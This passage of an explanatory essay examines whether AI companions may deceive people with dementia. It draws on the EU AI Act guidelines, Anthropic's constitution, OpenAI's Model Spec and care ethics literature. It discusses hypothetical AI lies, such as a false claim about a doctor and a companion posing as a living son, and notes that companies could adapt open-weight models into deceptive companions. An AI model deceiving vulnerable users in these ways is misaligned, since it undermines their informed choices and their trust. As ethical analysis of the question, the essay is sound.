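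The legal risk of lying also differs between human carers and robot companies. A carer's white lie usually leaves no record, but a robot company would probably have recordings of everything its product said. Cox and colleagues suggest that the company's central control over its robots could expose it to more lawsuits or require stricter oversight.

Assistants that disclose they are AI may take some of the market from deceptive ones. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* describes an app that answers calls from people with early-stage dementia in a relative's cloned voice but tells them that they are talking to AI. In a pilot study by Ewha Womans University, expressions of anxiety fell by 70% and carers reported less stress from repeated calls. An advertising agency launched the app as a campaign, and other researchers have yet to confirm the results.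 If they do, many families could get most of what they want without lying. But disclosure would not always prevent deception, because some callers might forget the notice and believe that they had spoken to their relative.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this definition depends on harmful outcomes, whereas they consider manipulation harmful in itself.

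The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the ban. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system can break the ban even if no human intended to deceive anyone, but the ban generally doesn't cover uses that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and stop smoking. They treat it as unlikely to cause significant harm because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

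The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", in which a system appeals to reason and emotion but explains its objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy notes that this exception also applies to a second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. That ban covers vulnerabilities due to age or disability, so it is especially relevant to people with dementia.

By this reasoning, the lie about Ruth's doctor is probably legal if its only effect is that she takes medicine she needs. If she had stopped taking the pills because they made her dizzy, and the lie led to a serious fall, the ban might well apply. This is an inference from guidelines that do not bind the courts. The Act's separate transparency rules generally require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An AI companion that posed as a living son could break these rules even if it harmed nobody.

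A test based on significant harm can also miss small harms to many people. Akbulut and colleagues warn that these could add up to a large harm to society. A thousand assistants that each told one seemingly harmless lie a day might make people generally less willing to believe true warnings.

### What AI companies allow

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is stricter than the law. Under it, Claude should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to love a disappointing gift, or create false impressions with technically true statements. That would rule out both the lie about Ruth's doctor and the exaggerated stroke warning. Claude may still choose what to emphasise. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight rather than claim that nothing could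 have been done.

The constitution also discourages paternalism and favors respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives. But its honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so whether Claude should help a ward manager set up a fake bus stop depends on the likely harms and benefits.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is more flexible. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not mislead the user by default, through false statements or important omissions. But explicit instructions from users, or from developers who build products on the model, can override this rule. Ruth could therefore ask for kind lies, and the rule by itself would not stop a company from building them into an app for her without her knowledge. It is less clear what should happen if her daughter sets up the assistant and gives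 the instructions as its user.

These rules cover only the two companies' own models, which do not always follow them. A small company that wanted to sell a deceptive companion could adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

### Whether to allow some kind lies

The strongest case for allowing some deception is that of a person with late-stage dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. The truth would hurt her, and she would soon forget it. Human carers already lie to people in her position, and defenders of fake bus stops in dementia care argue that the alternatives may include sedation or physical restraint. A machine that looks after her for hours at a time could give worse care than a kind human if it had to be strictly honest.

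A German position paper on dementia care, cited by Kolb, sets reasonable limits on this argument. It accepts fictional worlds only if they help a particular person in a specific situation, no other option is suitable, and saving staff work is not the main purpose. It also rejects standardised schemes.

The best argument against giving machines the same permission to deceive is that they lack one of the main excuses humans have. Cox and colleagues observe that carers sometimes deceive people because they are short of time and staff, but a machine does not get tired. In *The friend she needs to call*, Tober (2026) describes Margaret, a care-home resident who wants to phone her childhood friend Tommy every morning, although he died 20 years ago. The staff have little time for her story, but an AI companion could ask about the children's treehouse as patiently on the 32nd telling as on the first.

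This would often make a lie unnecessary, but Margaret may still insist on making the call, and Tober leaves open what the companion should say then. That seems to justify at most a narrow permission to lie to people who can no longer use the truth, once honest distraction has failed, and with respect for any wishes they expressed earlier. It would not cover Ruth, who can understand the facts about her pills and decide what to do.

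Even a narrow permission to deceive would be hard to build into a product. The German conditions require someone to judge each case, but a company would want to sell the same companion to thousands of families. Cox and colleagues ask how a robot could tell whom it may deceive and who would be better off with the truth. A mistake would mean lying to someone who could have understood the truth, and that person might be the most likely to discover the lie.
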